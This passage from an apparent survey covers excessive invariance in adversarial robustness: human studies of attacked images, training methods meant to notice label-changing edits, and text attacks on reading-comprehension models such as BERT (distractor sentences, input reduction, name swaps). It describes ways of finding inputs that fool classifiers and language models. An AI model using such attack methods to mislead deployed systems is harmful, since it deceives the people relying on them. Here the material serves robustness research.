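The deceptive images matter most for excessive invariance. This network changed its prediction on them just as people changed their answers, so they aren't invariance examples for it. But each lies in the ball around a test image, and that ball is the same for every network. A network that kept the original label throughout all 10,000 balls would mislabel all 284 deceptive images. At 8/255, a robust accuracy above about 97% would guarantee some invariance errors.

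These images also show how misleading dataset distances can be for photographs. Their ε\*(x) is at most 0.031, but the nearest training image with a different label is at least 0.220 away, seven times as far.

Any invariance errors the network makes would be among the 7,371 images on which it passed. A sensitivity attack isn't designed to find a picture that people read as a dog and the network still labels "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues didn't show people any of the 7,371 images. Their estimate of 90.46% human accuracy on the full attacked test set assumes that people would label all of them correctly.

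The counts are rough because the panel was only three researchers from one team. Some of the ambiguous photographs were probably hard to recognize even before the attack. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also missed 11% to 15% of the originals, depending on whether the 25% is a relative fall or a difference in percentage points. Errors on the originals aren't surprising, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

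Other features of the study make the count too low. One confident correct answer was enough to make an image valid, even if the other two people saw something else. Under the 70% agreement rule from the MNIST study, some of the 1,902 valid images would have no agreed label. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and Sharif and colleagues' results at a larger radius suggest that an attack designed to fool people would raise the count.

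Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of artificial data and extrapolated the trend. It levelled off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited computing and perfect data. They noticed that this nearly matches their separate estimate for people. The match fits their view that invalid images set the limit, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. The extrapolation goes far beyond any network yet trained, and the estimate for people comes from images that attack one network. An attacker who could search for each person's weaknesses would presumably lower that estimate.

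### Photographs at ImageNet's resolution

An ImageNet photograph has about fifty times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ℓ∞ limit leaves much more room to draw something new. Tramèr and colleagues refer to a pattern at 16/255, four times the usual radius, that can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random noise of that size does not have this effect.

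The pattern comes from *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018), which generated it with a technique that film studios use to draw natural-looking textures. In the paper's example, a faint pattern of bands over a picture of a tabby cat lowered the classifier's probability for "tabby" from 0.706 to 0.157, and "shower curtain" came first with 0.236. The classifier still gave a total of 0.354 to three kinds of cat, and no panel of people labelled the image. Co and colleagues presented the picture as a cat that the classifier gets wrong, which makes it a sensitivity example. It shows that a pattern of this size can suggest another class, but not that the correct label has changed.

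*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) had crowdworkers judge photographs attacked with at most ten steps of size 0.001. They agreed with 22.01% of the networks' predictions on the attacked images. Ambiguity in the original photographs is a more likely explanation than such a small attack changing their labels. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects or fit more than one of the 1,000 classes, and the workers only had to say whether the predicted class was acceptable. A worker who accepted "ambulance" for an attacked photograph might have accepted it for the original too.

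Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, avoided most of this overlap by using the nine categories of Restricted ImageNet, all animals. They altered photographs, within ℓ2 limits from 0.1 to 50, by attacking several ResNet-50 networks, one standard and the others adversarially trained. On a crowdsourcing site, 119 people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose a category. Results were much the same for exposures between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so the brief exposure is probably not the main cause of the errors.

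Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in Euclidean distance, and random changes of up to 30 don't disturb people's answers. Changes of size 30 that came from attacking the standard network hardly affected people either. When the changes came from a network adversarially trained at a radius of 3, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. A change still had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as it affected a second network of the same kind.

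Because people had to choose one of nine categories, a wrong answer could mean that they saw another animal or that they saw nothing clear. Gaziv and colleagues therefore also altered each photograph to make people see a particular category. At size 30, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target, with the same limit on the total change, made people no more likely to choose the target than leaving the image alone. This is strong evidence that a directed change of size 30 can often give a photograph a new label.

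The 60% doesn't measure how often people saw a convincing new animal, because they couldn't answer "none of these". A hint of feathers may be enough to make "bird" the best available answer. When the search started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the intended category 70% of the time, even though the researchers found that the images for some categories often didn't look convincing. The definition by Tramèr and colleagues lets people reject an image, so the rate of changed labels under it would probably be lower.

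### Each customary radius in turn

| Dataset and radius | Images with a new label in the ball | Images with no clear label | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.4 | for most digits, when altered by hand | some | too large |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | for about a quarter of digits, when altered by hand | some | too large for many digits |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | for about 3% of test images | for about 4% more | too large for a small share at least |
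| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | none shown | not tested | probably safe for clear photographs |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | none shown | not tested well | probably safe for most photographs |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3 | none shown | not tested well | probably safe for most photographs |

The judgements marked "probably" come from comparing distances across norms. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.7. An attack that uses most of its allowance at 8/255 therefore ends far outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, and the deceptive images probably lie outside it too. Sharif and colleagues needed a distance of 6, twelve times the usual radius, to reduce people's accuracy to 57%. A photograph that was already hard to recognise could still change label at a much smaller distance.

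For ImageNet, changing every colour value by 4/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 6.1, about a fifth of the size at which Gaziv and colleagues redirected most answers. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took a distance of 19, which is outside both of the usual balls. An ℓ2 radius of 3 allows colour values to change by 0.3 in a patch of only about 6 by 6 pixels, which rarely covers the labelled object in a photograph. The ℓ∞ ball is less certain, because it allows a faint change to the whole picture, and an attack can give that change much more structure than random noise has.

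SVHN is harder to judge because the only evidence is the distances between its images. The closest images from different classes are 0.094 apart, three times the usual radius of 8/255, but the CIFAR-10 results show that the true margin can be several times smaller than the distance in the dataset. Some pairs of digits, such as 3 and 8, also differ by only a few strokes, and in a low-contrast photograph a change of 8/255 might add or remove a stroke.

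## Training image classifiers to notice changes that matter

A smaller training radius removes the errors that robust training requires, but it doesn't train a classifier to respond when the correct label changes. Even the undefended ResNet-18 that Tramèr and colleagues tested disagreed with people on a fifth of the relabelled ℓ0 digits. Researchers have tried to make networks use all the label information in an image, trained them on label-changing images, and relaxed the requirement that every image in the ball keep its label.

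### Leaving no clue unused

In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues start from their invertible classifier, whose logits $z_s$ and unused outputs $z_n$ together contain exactly the label information that the image x contains. The chain rule of mutual information also splits that total as

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n).$$

The dataset fixes the left side, so lowering the first term on the right must raise the second by the same amount. If $z_n$ contains no information about the label, the logits must contain all the information the image has about it.

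Suppose the label is a single bit, and either the strokes of a digit or a planted pixel is enough to determine it. A network can encode the pixel in $z_s$ and the strokes in $z_n$. The logits $z_s$ then predict the label perfectly, which is all that ordinary cross-entropy rewards. But they add no label information beyond what $z_n$ already contains, so the equation is 1 = 1 + 0. Removing the label information from $z_n$ changes the equation to 1 = 0 + 1.

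To push the network that way, Jacobsen and colleagues add a second classifier, the nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from $z_n$ alone. Writing p for the probability that the main classifier gives the correct label and q for the nuisance classifier's, the independence cross-entropy loss is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\theta_{nc}}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\log q_{\theta_{nc}}(y\mid z_n)\big].$$

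The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The nuisance classifier adjusts its weights $\theta_{nc}$ to raise the second term, while the network adjusts $\theta$ to lower it. If the nuisance classifier gives the right digit a probability of 0.99, the second term is about −0.01. If it can do no better than give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, the term is −2.30, so the network can lower the term by moving label information out of $z_n$. In practice, the researchers add a third term that fits $z_n$ to a simple distribution, which makes training more stable.

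The second term gives only a lower bound on the label information in $z_n$. A weak nuisance classifier can fail to predict the label even when $z_n$ contains the information, so the game works only if this classifier is strong.

### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 6 of the paper concerns what happens when the data change, for instance when the planted pixel disappears. Write D for the training distribution and A for the altered one. The theorem assumes that training has succeeded completely, so that $I_D(y;z_n)=0$, and that

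$$I_A(y;z_n)\le I_D(y;z_n),\qquad I_A(y;z_s\mid z_n)\le I_A(y;z_s).$$

The first inequality means that the change doesn't make $z_n$ more informative about the label. The second excludes cases where $z_s$ is more informative in combination with $z_n$ than on its own. The stated conclusion is $I_A(y;z_s)=I_D(y;x)$, meaning that after the change the logits still contain all the label information in the original data.

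The proof establishes slightly less than the printed conclusion. Under the assumptions, $I_A(y;z_n)$ is zero, so the chain rule makes $I_A(y;x)$ equal to $I_A(y;z_s\mid z_n)$, which is at most $I_A(y;z_s)$. The logits are computed from x and can't contain more label information than x does, so $I_A(y;z_s)=I_A(y;x)$, the label information in the *altered* data. The printed conclusion therefore also requires the altered data to contain the same amount of label information as the original. If someone blurred every digit until it was illegible, no network could keep the original amount.

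The first inequality constrains the network as well as the data. Let s stand for the strokes and p for the planted pixel, with both equal to 0 for one class and 1 for the other. An invertible network could compute $z_s=p$ and $z_n=s-p$. On the training data, the logits are always right and $z_n$ is always 0, so a nuisance classifier can learn nothing from it. Once the pixel is removed, p is 0 for every image, so the logits are constant and $z_n$ equals s, which contains the whole label. This network fully achieves the aim of the loss, but its logits ignore the digit. The theorem excludes such a network by assumption, but nothing in the original data would reveal the problem.

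Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the logits contain information about the label, not that the classifier's answers are correct. A classifier that always outputs the digit after the correct one is always wrong, even though its logits completely determine the label.

### A planted pixel and a planted texture

To test the loss, Jacobsen and colleagues made two versions of MNIST, which they call shiftMNIST. In one, the position of a single pixel near the left border reveals the digit during training, and at test time the pixel is missing. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture during training, and the test images pair digits and textures at random. All the networks made almost no errors on the training data, then failed on the altered test images:

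| Network and loss | Error without the planted pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

With the same architecture, the new loss lowers the error by 22 percentage points for the pixel and 14 for the textures. The paper's headline gains of 38 and 28 points compare the invertible network with the ResNet, so they include the effect of changing the architecture. The paper gives the first gain as 38.33 points, but its printed error rates differ by 39.1.

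These error rates are still high for digits that people can read easily. A likely reason is that training never came close to meeting the theorem's starting condition. On ordinary MNIST, a new nuisance classifier, trained after the main network was finished, had an error of 0.34% when the network had been trained with the ordinary loss and 27.7% when it had been trained with the new one. Even with the new loss, at least about half of the label information was still in $z_n$, because a classifier that is right 72.3% of the time on ten equally common digits needs at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits that identify a digit (by Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information). Jacobsen and colleagues, however, take the higher error as a sign that most of the label information had been removed.

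The images look better than that figure suggests. When the researchers kept one digit's logits and gradually replaced its $z_n$ with another digit's, the ordinary network's image turned into the other digit. With the new loss, only the writing style changed. Some of the remaining information may be about style, since slant or stroke width can hint at which digit someone wrote. However, this evidence is a set of example images that no panel of people labeled.

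The pixel test is also an indirect test of excessive invariance. Deleting the pixel changes the network's answer but not the human label, so the result is a sensitivity example under the definitions used for norm balls. However, it shows that the network was not using the strokes. The paper reports no attack inside a norm ball, so it does not show whether the loss makes ordinary adversarial examples easier or harder to find.

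### Modelling the whole image

A more recent approach doesn't use a second player. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, train a model of what images of each class look like, then choose the class under which an image is most probable. Their diffusion model does this by adding noise to the image and checking which class label lets it remove the noise most accurately. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut fits most of the training data, because the loss on those examples is close to zero. A model of the whole image has to represent the strokes as well as the planted pixel.

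Li and colleagues tested this on datasets with natural shortcuts. One task was to recognize blond hair in celebrity portraits, where almost none of the blond people are men. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, was 50.5% for an ordinary classifier and 69.4% for the generative one, although rebalancing the classes reached 68.9%. On bird pictures the gain was much larger, from 32.2% to 79.4%. The cleanest comparison used identical networks on a text dataset, where the generative version raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%.

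None of these tests involved either kind of adversary, and an older result is a reason for caution. ABS, the digit classifier of Schott and colleagues, is also generative, yet it agreed with people less often than the undefended ResNet-18 on the relabelled ℓ0 digits. This is possibly because changing about 25 pixels leaves more than 750 unchanged, and a model of the whole image takes all of them into account. Li and colleagues also found in a simple simulation that the generative approach loses its advantage when the feature that determines the label is noisy.

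### Adding label-changing images to the training set

A direct remedy is to train the network on images whose digit has changed, using the new digit as the label, so that a 3 turned into a 5 is labeled 5. Rauter and colleagues tried this with the 500 generated digits that they had asked ten people to relabel, using the most common answer as the training label. For comparison, they also trained on 500 images that kept the label of the digit the attack had started from.

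They first did this in sequence, training a network either normally or adversarially and then continuing with the label-changing images alone. In a separate run, they started from the normally trained network and mixed the 500 images into every round of adversarial training, together with 1,000 freshly attacked digits. They ran the same tests as in their replication, whose two networks appear in the first two rows:

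| Starting network | Further training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | none | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Normal | label-changing images, copied labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial | label-changing images, copied labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Normal | label-changing images, human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
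| Adversarial | label-changing images, human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Normal | both kinds together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Copied labels do so much damage because they train the network to make the error. If x′ is a 3 that people now read as a 5, its copied label is still 3, and the loss is lowest when the network outputs 3 for both x and x′, which by definition makes x′ an invariance example. Ordinary adversarial training can do the same by accident, but here the researchers supplied such images on purpose.

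With human labels, training in sequence reduced the earlier robustness from 88.9% to 52.1%. Training on both kinds together gave the best balance. Compared with adversarial training alone, agreement with people rose by 13 percentage points and robust accuracy fell by 10. If both kinds of attack are equally common, the combined score rises slightly, from 73.4% to 75.0%. Rauter and colleagues calculate that joint training scores best when invariance attacks make up between 43% and 90% of all attacks.

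Training was unstable. After 923 rounds, the network reached 87% robust accuracy and 76% agreement, making it nearly as robust as a network trained with adversarial training alone, with agreement 18 points higher. But this result was picked from a favourable moment on a fluctuating curve, and each percentage comes from only 100 test images.

Joint training repaired only part of the harm from adversarial training, and agreement never exceeded the 80% achieved by the network with no defence. Five hundred examples are few next to the 60,000 ordinary digits in MNIST, but more examples wouldn't resolve the conflict between adversarial training and the human labels. Where the ball of radius 0.3 around a 3 contains a 5, adversarial training teaches the network to output "3" for an image whose human label is "5".

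### Metric learning and the wrong neighbour

Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, add both kinds of altered image in a different way. Metric learning trains a network to place related inputs close together in its internal representation. Their loss works on triplets, each made of an original image (the anchor), an image that should be near it (the positive) and an image of another class that should be further away (the negative). For two representations u and v, the distance is

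$$D(u,v)=1-\frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which depends only on the angle between them. The loss is positive until the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by a fixed margin.

They trained on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method as the sensitivity attack and the method of Tramèr and colleagues as the invariance attack, and averaged three runs:

| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity attack | Invariance attack |
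|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With triplets for sensitivity examples | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| With triplets for both kinds | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

The loss treats the label-changing images as *positives*, so it pulls a 3 that has become a 5 towards the original 3. This is another form of the copied-label mistake, even though the approach appears to make progress on both errors. To teach the difference, the loss would have to treat the changed image as a negative for the original 3 or as a positive for some other 5.

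Ovalle and colleagues also don't state which label counts as correct in the last column. If it is the label people give the altered digit, 87.80% is an improvement, but if it is the label of the starting digit, the network has become more invariant, as one would expect from the way the loss treats these images. The sensitivity test is weak too, because the fast gradient sign method takes a single step and stronger attacks find many changes that it misses.

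### A radius for each image

Other methods try to avoid training on label-changing images. Training with one large radius for every image can make a classifier much less accurate. With *SORA* (2026), a fast method of adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs falls from 87.9% at a training radius of 4/255 to 67.7% at 16/255.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, blame this loss on images that lie close to another class. Their example is a bird photograph with an image that looks like a deer inside its 8/255 ball. The deer-like image isn't in the training set, so it doesn't contradict the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between training images of different classes.

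Their method keeps a separate radius for each training image. After a few rounds with the usual radius of 8/255, it proceeds as follows for an image whose radius is currently 8 (in steps of 1/255):

1. Attack the image within a slightly larger ball, of radius 9.9. If the network still gives the right label, propose 9.9.
2. Otherwise, attack within radius 8. If the network withstands this attack, propose 8.
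3. If that fails too, propose 6.1.
4. Move a tenth of the way from the old radius to the proposed one, to 8.19, 8 or 7.81, and train on an attack of that size.

Training uses unaltered images when the network misclassifies them before any attack. The average radius settles at about 11, above the usual 8, though some images end up with a much smaller radius.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was slightly lower (41.2% against 42.4%). On ImageNet, where the comparison network was trained with a uniform radius of 16/255, the new method classified 62.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 51.0%. Its accuracy under attack was higher at 4/255 (61.5% against 50.9%) but lower at 16/255 (22.7% against 35.8%).

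Ideally, each radius would stop just short of ε\*(x), where the correct label changes. The procedure instead adjusts the radius according to whether an attack can change the *network's* answer. This works for the bird, because a network that recognizes the deer changes its answer and the radius shrinks. If the network is already too invariant, the same rule makes it more so. Suppose it still outputs "3" after the 3 has become a 5. The attack counts as a failure, the radius grows, and the next round trains the network to output "3" over an even larger region.

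Balaji and colleagues show photographs with small radii that look ambiguous, and some visibly turn into another class at 16/255. This suggests the network's boundary is a fair guide for those images. They didn't have people label altered images, nor did they look for cases where the network wrongly kept its answer.

A recent successor, *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), has the same limitation because it relies on signals from the network being trained. It sets each image's radius from the rank of the network's confidence in that image, and softens the target label according to the network's current accuracy.

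### Letting the target label move

With a softer target, the perturbation ball can stay large even if the label changes inside it. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) aim for a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some attacked images look like another class and others look unchanged. They want the network to keep its prediction when people would still give the image its original label, and to match people's judgment when the label changes. Because people can't label every image during training, Addepalli and colleagues build attacks intended to produce one kind of image or the other.

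Oracle-aligned adversarial training starts with a small perturbation radius and gradually increases it. Up to a radius of 12/255, the method is close to ordinary adversarial training. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

One kind of training example uses changes that should preserve the label. The attack that makes these changes tries to raise the network's loss but is penalized for any increase in LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The network is trained to match its output on the original photograph. The usual LPIPS network failed to separate label-preserving changes from label-altering ones, so Addepalli and colleagues compute the distance with an averaged copy of the robust network they are training.

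The other kind uses changes that may alter the label. It attacks the photograph without the penalty, at a radius of at least 16/255, because attacks on robust networks tend to make an image look like a different class. It then cuts the change back to the current radius and trains the network on the result. If δ̂ is the full change, the target is a mixture:

$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta).$$

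Say the network gives a frog photograph 0.90 for "frog" and 0.05 for "deer", and gives the fully altered version 0.30 and 0.60. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.75 for "frog" and 0.19 for "deer". The network is therefore trained to be less confident in "frog" but still to rank it first. Here, "deer" would have the higher target only if α were below about 0.26, and the method raises α as training goes on.

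The results are good by the usual measures. On a large network, accuracy on unaltered images was 85.3%, about the same as the strongest comparison method's. Robust accuracy rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255. At 16/255, it rose from 30.9% to 35.3% against two attacks that don't use the network's gradient and therefore seldom alter what the image shows.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the mixed target works as intended. When Addepalli and colleagues set α to 1 in a smaller network, accuracy at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 23.7% under a gradient-based attack but stayed at 31.2% under one of the gradient-free attacks. Unlike gradient-free attacks, gradient-based ones tend to make an image look like a different class, so keeping the original label on those images is not clearly an advantage. However, the differences are small, and the researchers didn't test whether the network's answers on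 such images match people's.

The stand-in for people is again the network. If it sees a frog in the picture that people read as a deer, both halves of the mixture say "frog" and the target repeats the error. A fixed teacher network could break that circle. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a family of methods whose loss includes the term

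$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)/T,\;f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)/T\big),$$

where KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, $\theta_0$ is the teacher and T controls how soft the probabilities are. The teacher judges the *altered* image, as an oracle should. The rest of the loss still uses the original label with weight 1 − λ, though, and a teacher that is itself excessively invariant will pass the fault on.

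### Where the new labels come from

These methods differ most in how they find out what an altered image shows:

| Method | Source of labels for altered images | Test for sensitivity errors | Test for invariance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence cross-entropy | none needed | none in a norm ball | planted clues, example images |
| Generative classifiers of Li and colleagues | none needed | none in a norm ball | shortcuts in data only |
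| Joint training | ten people, 500 images | yes | yes, on 100 images |
| Metric learning | treated as close to the original | one-step attack | yes, but scoring unclear |
| Radius for each image | the network's own answer | yes | no |
| Oracle-aligned training | the network's own answer and LPIPS | yes | no |

Only joint training has a clear result on both errors in a classifier, and it is also the only method that used human judgements of the altered images in its training set. The methods that scale to photographs avoid the expense of collecting those judgements by relying on the network, whose reliability is in doubt.

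In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) studies a task where the oracle is a formula. The task is to find the corners of a cube from a 41×41-pixel picture of it. For any picture, Avrutskiy defines the right answer as the cube whose image is nearest in Euclidean distance. This isn't classification, but the same two errors occur, since the output can change when the cube hasn't moved, or stay the same when it has.

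The cube can move in six ways, three shifts and three rotations. Close to a real picture of the cube, the part of a small change that matches one of these motions changes the right answer, and the remainder does not. Avrutskiy computes the correct response to random changes and trains the network to respond by that amount, where ordinary robust training would ask for no response. If N is one output of the network and O the corresponding output of the oracle, the direction

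$$\nabla O-\frac{\nabla N\cdot\nabla O}{\|\nabla N\|^2}\,\nabla N$$

changes the right answer and leaves the network's alone. Swapping N and O gives a direction for a sensitivity attack. If the two gradients are equal, both directions vanish, so there is no trade-off left to make.

For comparison, Avrutskiy trained the same networks on pictures with random noise and the original answer. The last two columns give the rate at which the error grows, per unit of Euclidean distance, along the worst direction of each kind:

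| Training | Weights | Error on clean pictures | Sensitivity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, same answer | 4 million | 2.47% | 17.0% | 15.3% |
| Random noise, same answer | 20 million | 4.91% | 15.7% | 16.8% |
| Oracle's response | 4 million | 0.77% | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Oracle's response | 20 million | 0.46% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

The larger network also had two extra layers and was trained somewhat longer. When trained to match the oracle's response, it did better on every measure. When trained with noise and a constant answer, it was less accurate and more open to invariance attacks. Adding more noise to the 4-million-weight network kept reducing its sensitivity, but beyond a standard deviation of about 0.1, invariance attacks became more effective and overall vulnerability rose. This is the same trade-off seen on MNIST, here measured without human judgement.

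The method needs a smooth description of every valid picture and of how the right answer changes with the picture, which nobody has for photographs of birds and deer. Avrutskiy suggests using the method for images made by rendering software and for reconstructing images from certain physical measurements.

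## Language models that keep their answer when the meaning changes

It is often easy to tell when an edit to a text changes the correct label. For example, adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the correct answer. Researchers have therefore been able to generate label-changing examples automatically and test language models on thousands of them. This is harder with photographs, because nobody has an easy way to tell whether an altered image has a new correct label.

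### Allowed edits in place of a norm ball

Text has no natural norm ball. The closest equivalent of the ℓ0 distance is the number of changed words, which reflects changes in meaning no better than the number of changed pixels does for images. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, illustrate this with two pairs of sentences. "How old are you" and "What's your age" share no words but mean the same thing. "You need to install Ubuntu" and "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

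Changing one word is already about the smallest edit possible, so a smaller radius doesn't help. Researchers instead specify which kinds of edit they allow, such as replacing a word with its antonym. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) defines invariance examples over a set of allowed edits, with the same conditions on the model and the oracle as for images. It also warns that whether an antonym changes the label depends on the task.

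Sensitivity attacks are easier to build than invariance attacks for images, but harder for text. Faint noise almost never alters what a photograph shows, whereas a sensitivity attack on text has to reword a sentence without changing its meaning. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, point out that this requires synonym lists or automatic paraphrases, both of which are incomplete and noisy. An invariance attack on text only has to change the meaning, which can be done by substituting names from almost any list.

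For questions about a passage, the oracle is a reader, who may judge that an altered question has a different correct answer, has no answer in the passage, or makes no sense. If the model is allowed to output "no answer", that is the correct label in the second case. The third case has no correct label and corresponds to ⊥ in the definition by Tramèr and colleagues.

Papers on text call invariance examples obstinate, undersensitive or over-stable. Jia and Liang used "overstability" for a slightly different error in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They worked with SQuAD, a dataset of over 100,000 questions answered by phrases from Wikipedia paragraphs. They added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the question unchanged. In one example, a model correctly answered that John Elway was the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl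 XXXIII. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean". Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

The correct answer is still John Elway but the model's output has changed, so in the terms used for images this is a sensitivity example. Jia and Liang still had a good reason for their term. Their program writes the distracting sentence by altering the question, for instance replacing "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", and then supplying a made-up answer to the new question. A model that takes its answer from that sentence is treating the altered question as if it were the original. A more direct test is to give the model the altered question and check whether its answer changes.

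### Deleting the question

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from an input one at a time for as long as the model kept its answer. They call the procedure input reduction. The importance of word $x_i$ is the drop in the probability of the model's original answer y when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i}).$$

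At each step, the program deletes the least important word. It estimates importance from a gradient, which takes a single pass through the model instead of one pass per word. It also keeps several partly shortened versions at once to find the shortest version that preserves the answer.

The model correctly answered the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.3 words. The results were similar for questions about pictures and for SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

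Feng and colleagues then tested people on 200 examples from each task. On SQuAD, people's F1 score fell from 81% with the full question to 32% with the reduced one. On questions about pictures, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. People also chose between reduced inputs and inputs with words removed at random, and they picked each about half the time.

Most reduced inputs are not invariance examples in the strict sense, because a question like "did" has no correct answer. Feng and colleagues call them rubbish examples, meaning inputs that a person would assign to no class. The SQuAD model had to output some phrase even for these inputs, since every question in its dataset has an answer in the paragraph, so its clearest fault is its confidence. Some reduced inputs are not rubbish. On sentence pairs that contradict each other, people were still right 61% of the time after the reduction, well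 above the third expected from guessing.

When a program deletes a question's words one at a time, the first deletion can be more informative than the last. A paragraph about the 2016 Super Bowl mentions that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. For a question about where the Broncos practised, the program rated "Broncos" the least important word and deleted it first. Nobody can tell which team the shortened question is about, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would properly test whether the model keeps its answer when the meaning changes, because the passage also contains the new answer.

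### Requests with the opposite meaning

Niu and Bansal studied programs that reply to messages in technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They reversed the meaning of each message by negating its first verb or replacing a word with its antonym. They scored replies by how well the technical terms matched those in a person's reply to the original message. A good program should reply differently to the reversed message, so its score should fall.

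One program's F1 score for technical verbs barely changed, from 5.94% on the original messages to 6.06% with negation and 5.85% with antonyms. Neither of the two programs tested showed a statistically significant difference.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that scores 6% on the original messages has rarely given the right reply in the first place. The program also did not keep its answer. Niu and Bansal measured how similar its replies were before and after each edit, on a scale where 1 means the same. The similarity was 0.69 with negation, 0.66 with antonyms, and 0.71 with swapped neighbouring words, which usually leave the meaning intact. Reversing a request therefore changed the replies about as much as a harmless slip did, so the program failed to distinguish the two.

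Nobody wrote correct replies to the reversed messages. Niu and Bansal acknowledge that some of these messages may not call for any legitimate action, but argue that the program should still give a new response, such as an apology that it can't help.

In their other task, two programs each have a private list of records and chat to find the one record that both lists contain. The pair succeeded 94% of the time. When the researchers randomly replaced every word of the chat except the names of people, schools and companies, the pair succeeded 95% of the time. With the names randomized too, the rate was still 82%, because each program could also propose records from its list and see the other's proposals. These results show that the programs used nothing in each other's sentences except the names. They aren't invariance errors, because the random messages have no meaning and the programs completed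 the task correctly.

### Questions that the passage doesn't answer

Welbl and colleagues designed a test in which most altered questions have a well-defined correct output. They used SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that includes over 43,000 unanswerable questions, and BERT, a language model that they trained to output "no answer" where appropriate. Their program replaces names in a question with other names of the same type, or ordinary words with others of the same part of speech. It searches for an altered question q′ about the passage t for which the model gives its old answer ŷ with *higher* probability than before:

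$$P(\hat y\mid t,q')>P(\hat y\mid t,q).$$

One passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed after the Spanish attack, it gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

With up to six replacements and 256 candidates at each step, swapping names succeeded for 54.7% of questions. Swapping ordinary words reached 95% with a large enough search. The researchers then read 100 successful alterations of each kind:

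| What a reader finds in the altered question | Names swapped | Other words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| A different answer, or none in the passage | 84% | 51% |
| The same answer as before | 5% | 15% |
| Incoherent meaning | 5% | 24% |
| A grammatical error | 6% | 10% |

Counting only the alterations in the first row brings the rates for the two attacks much closer, to about 46% for names and 48% for other words. The true rates may be higher, because a question with one faulty alteration may also have a good one.

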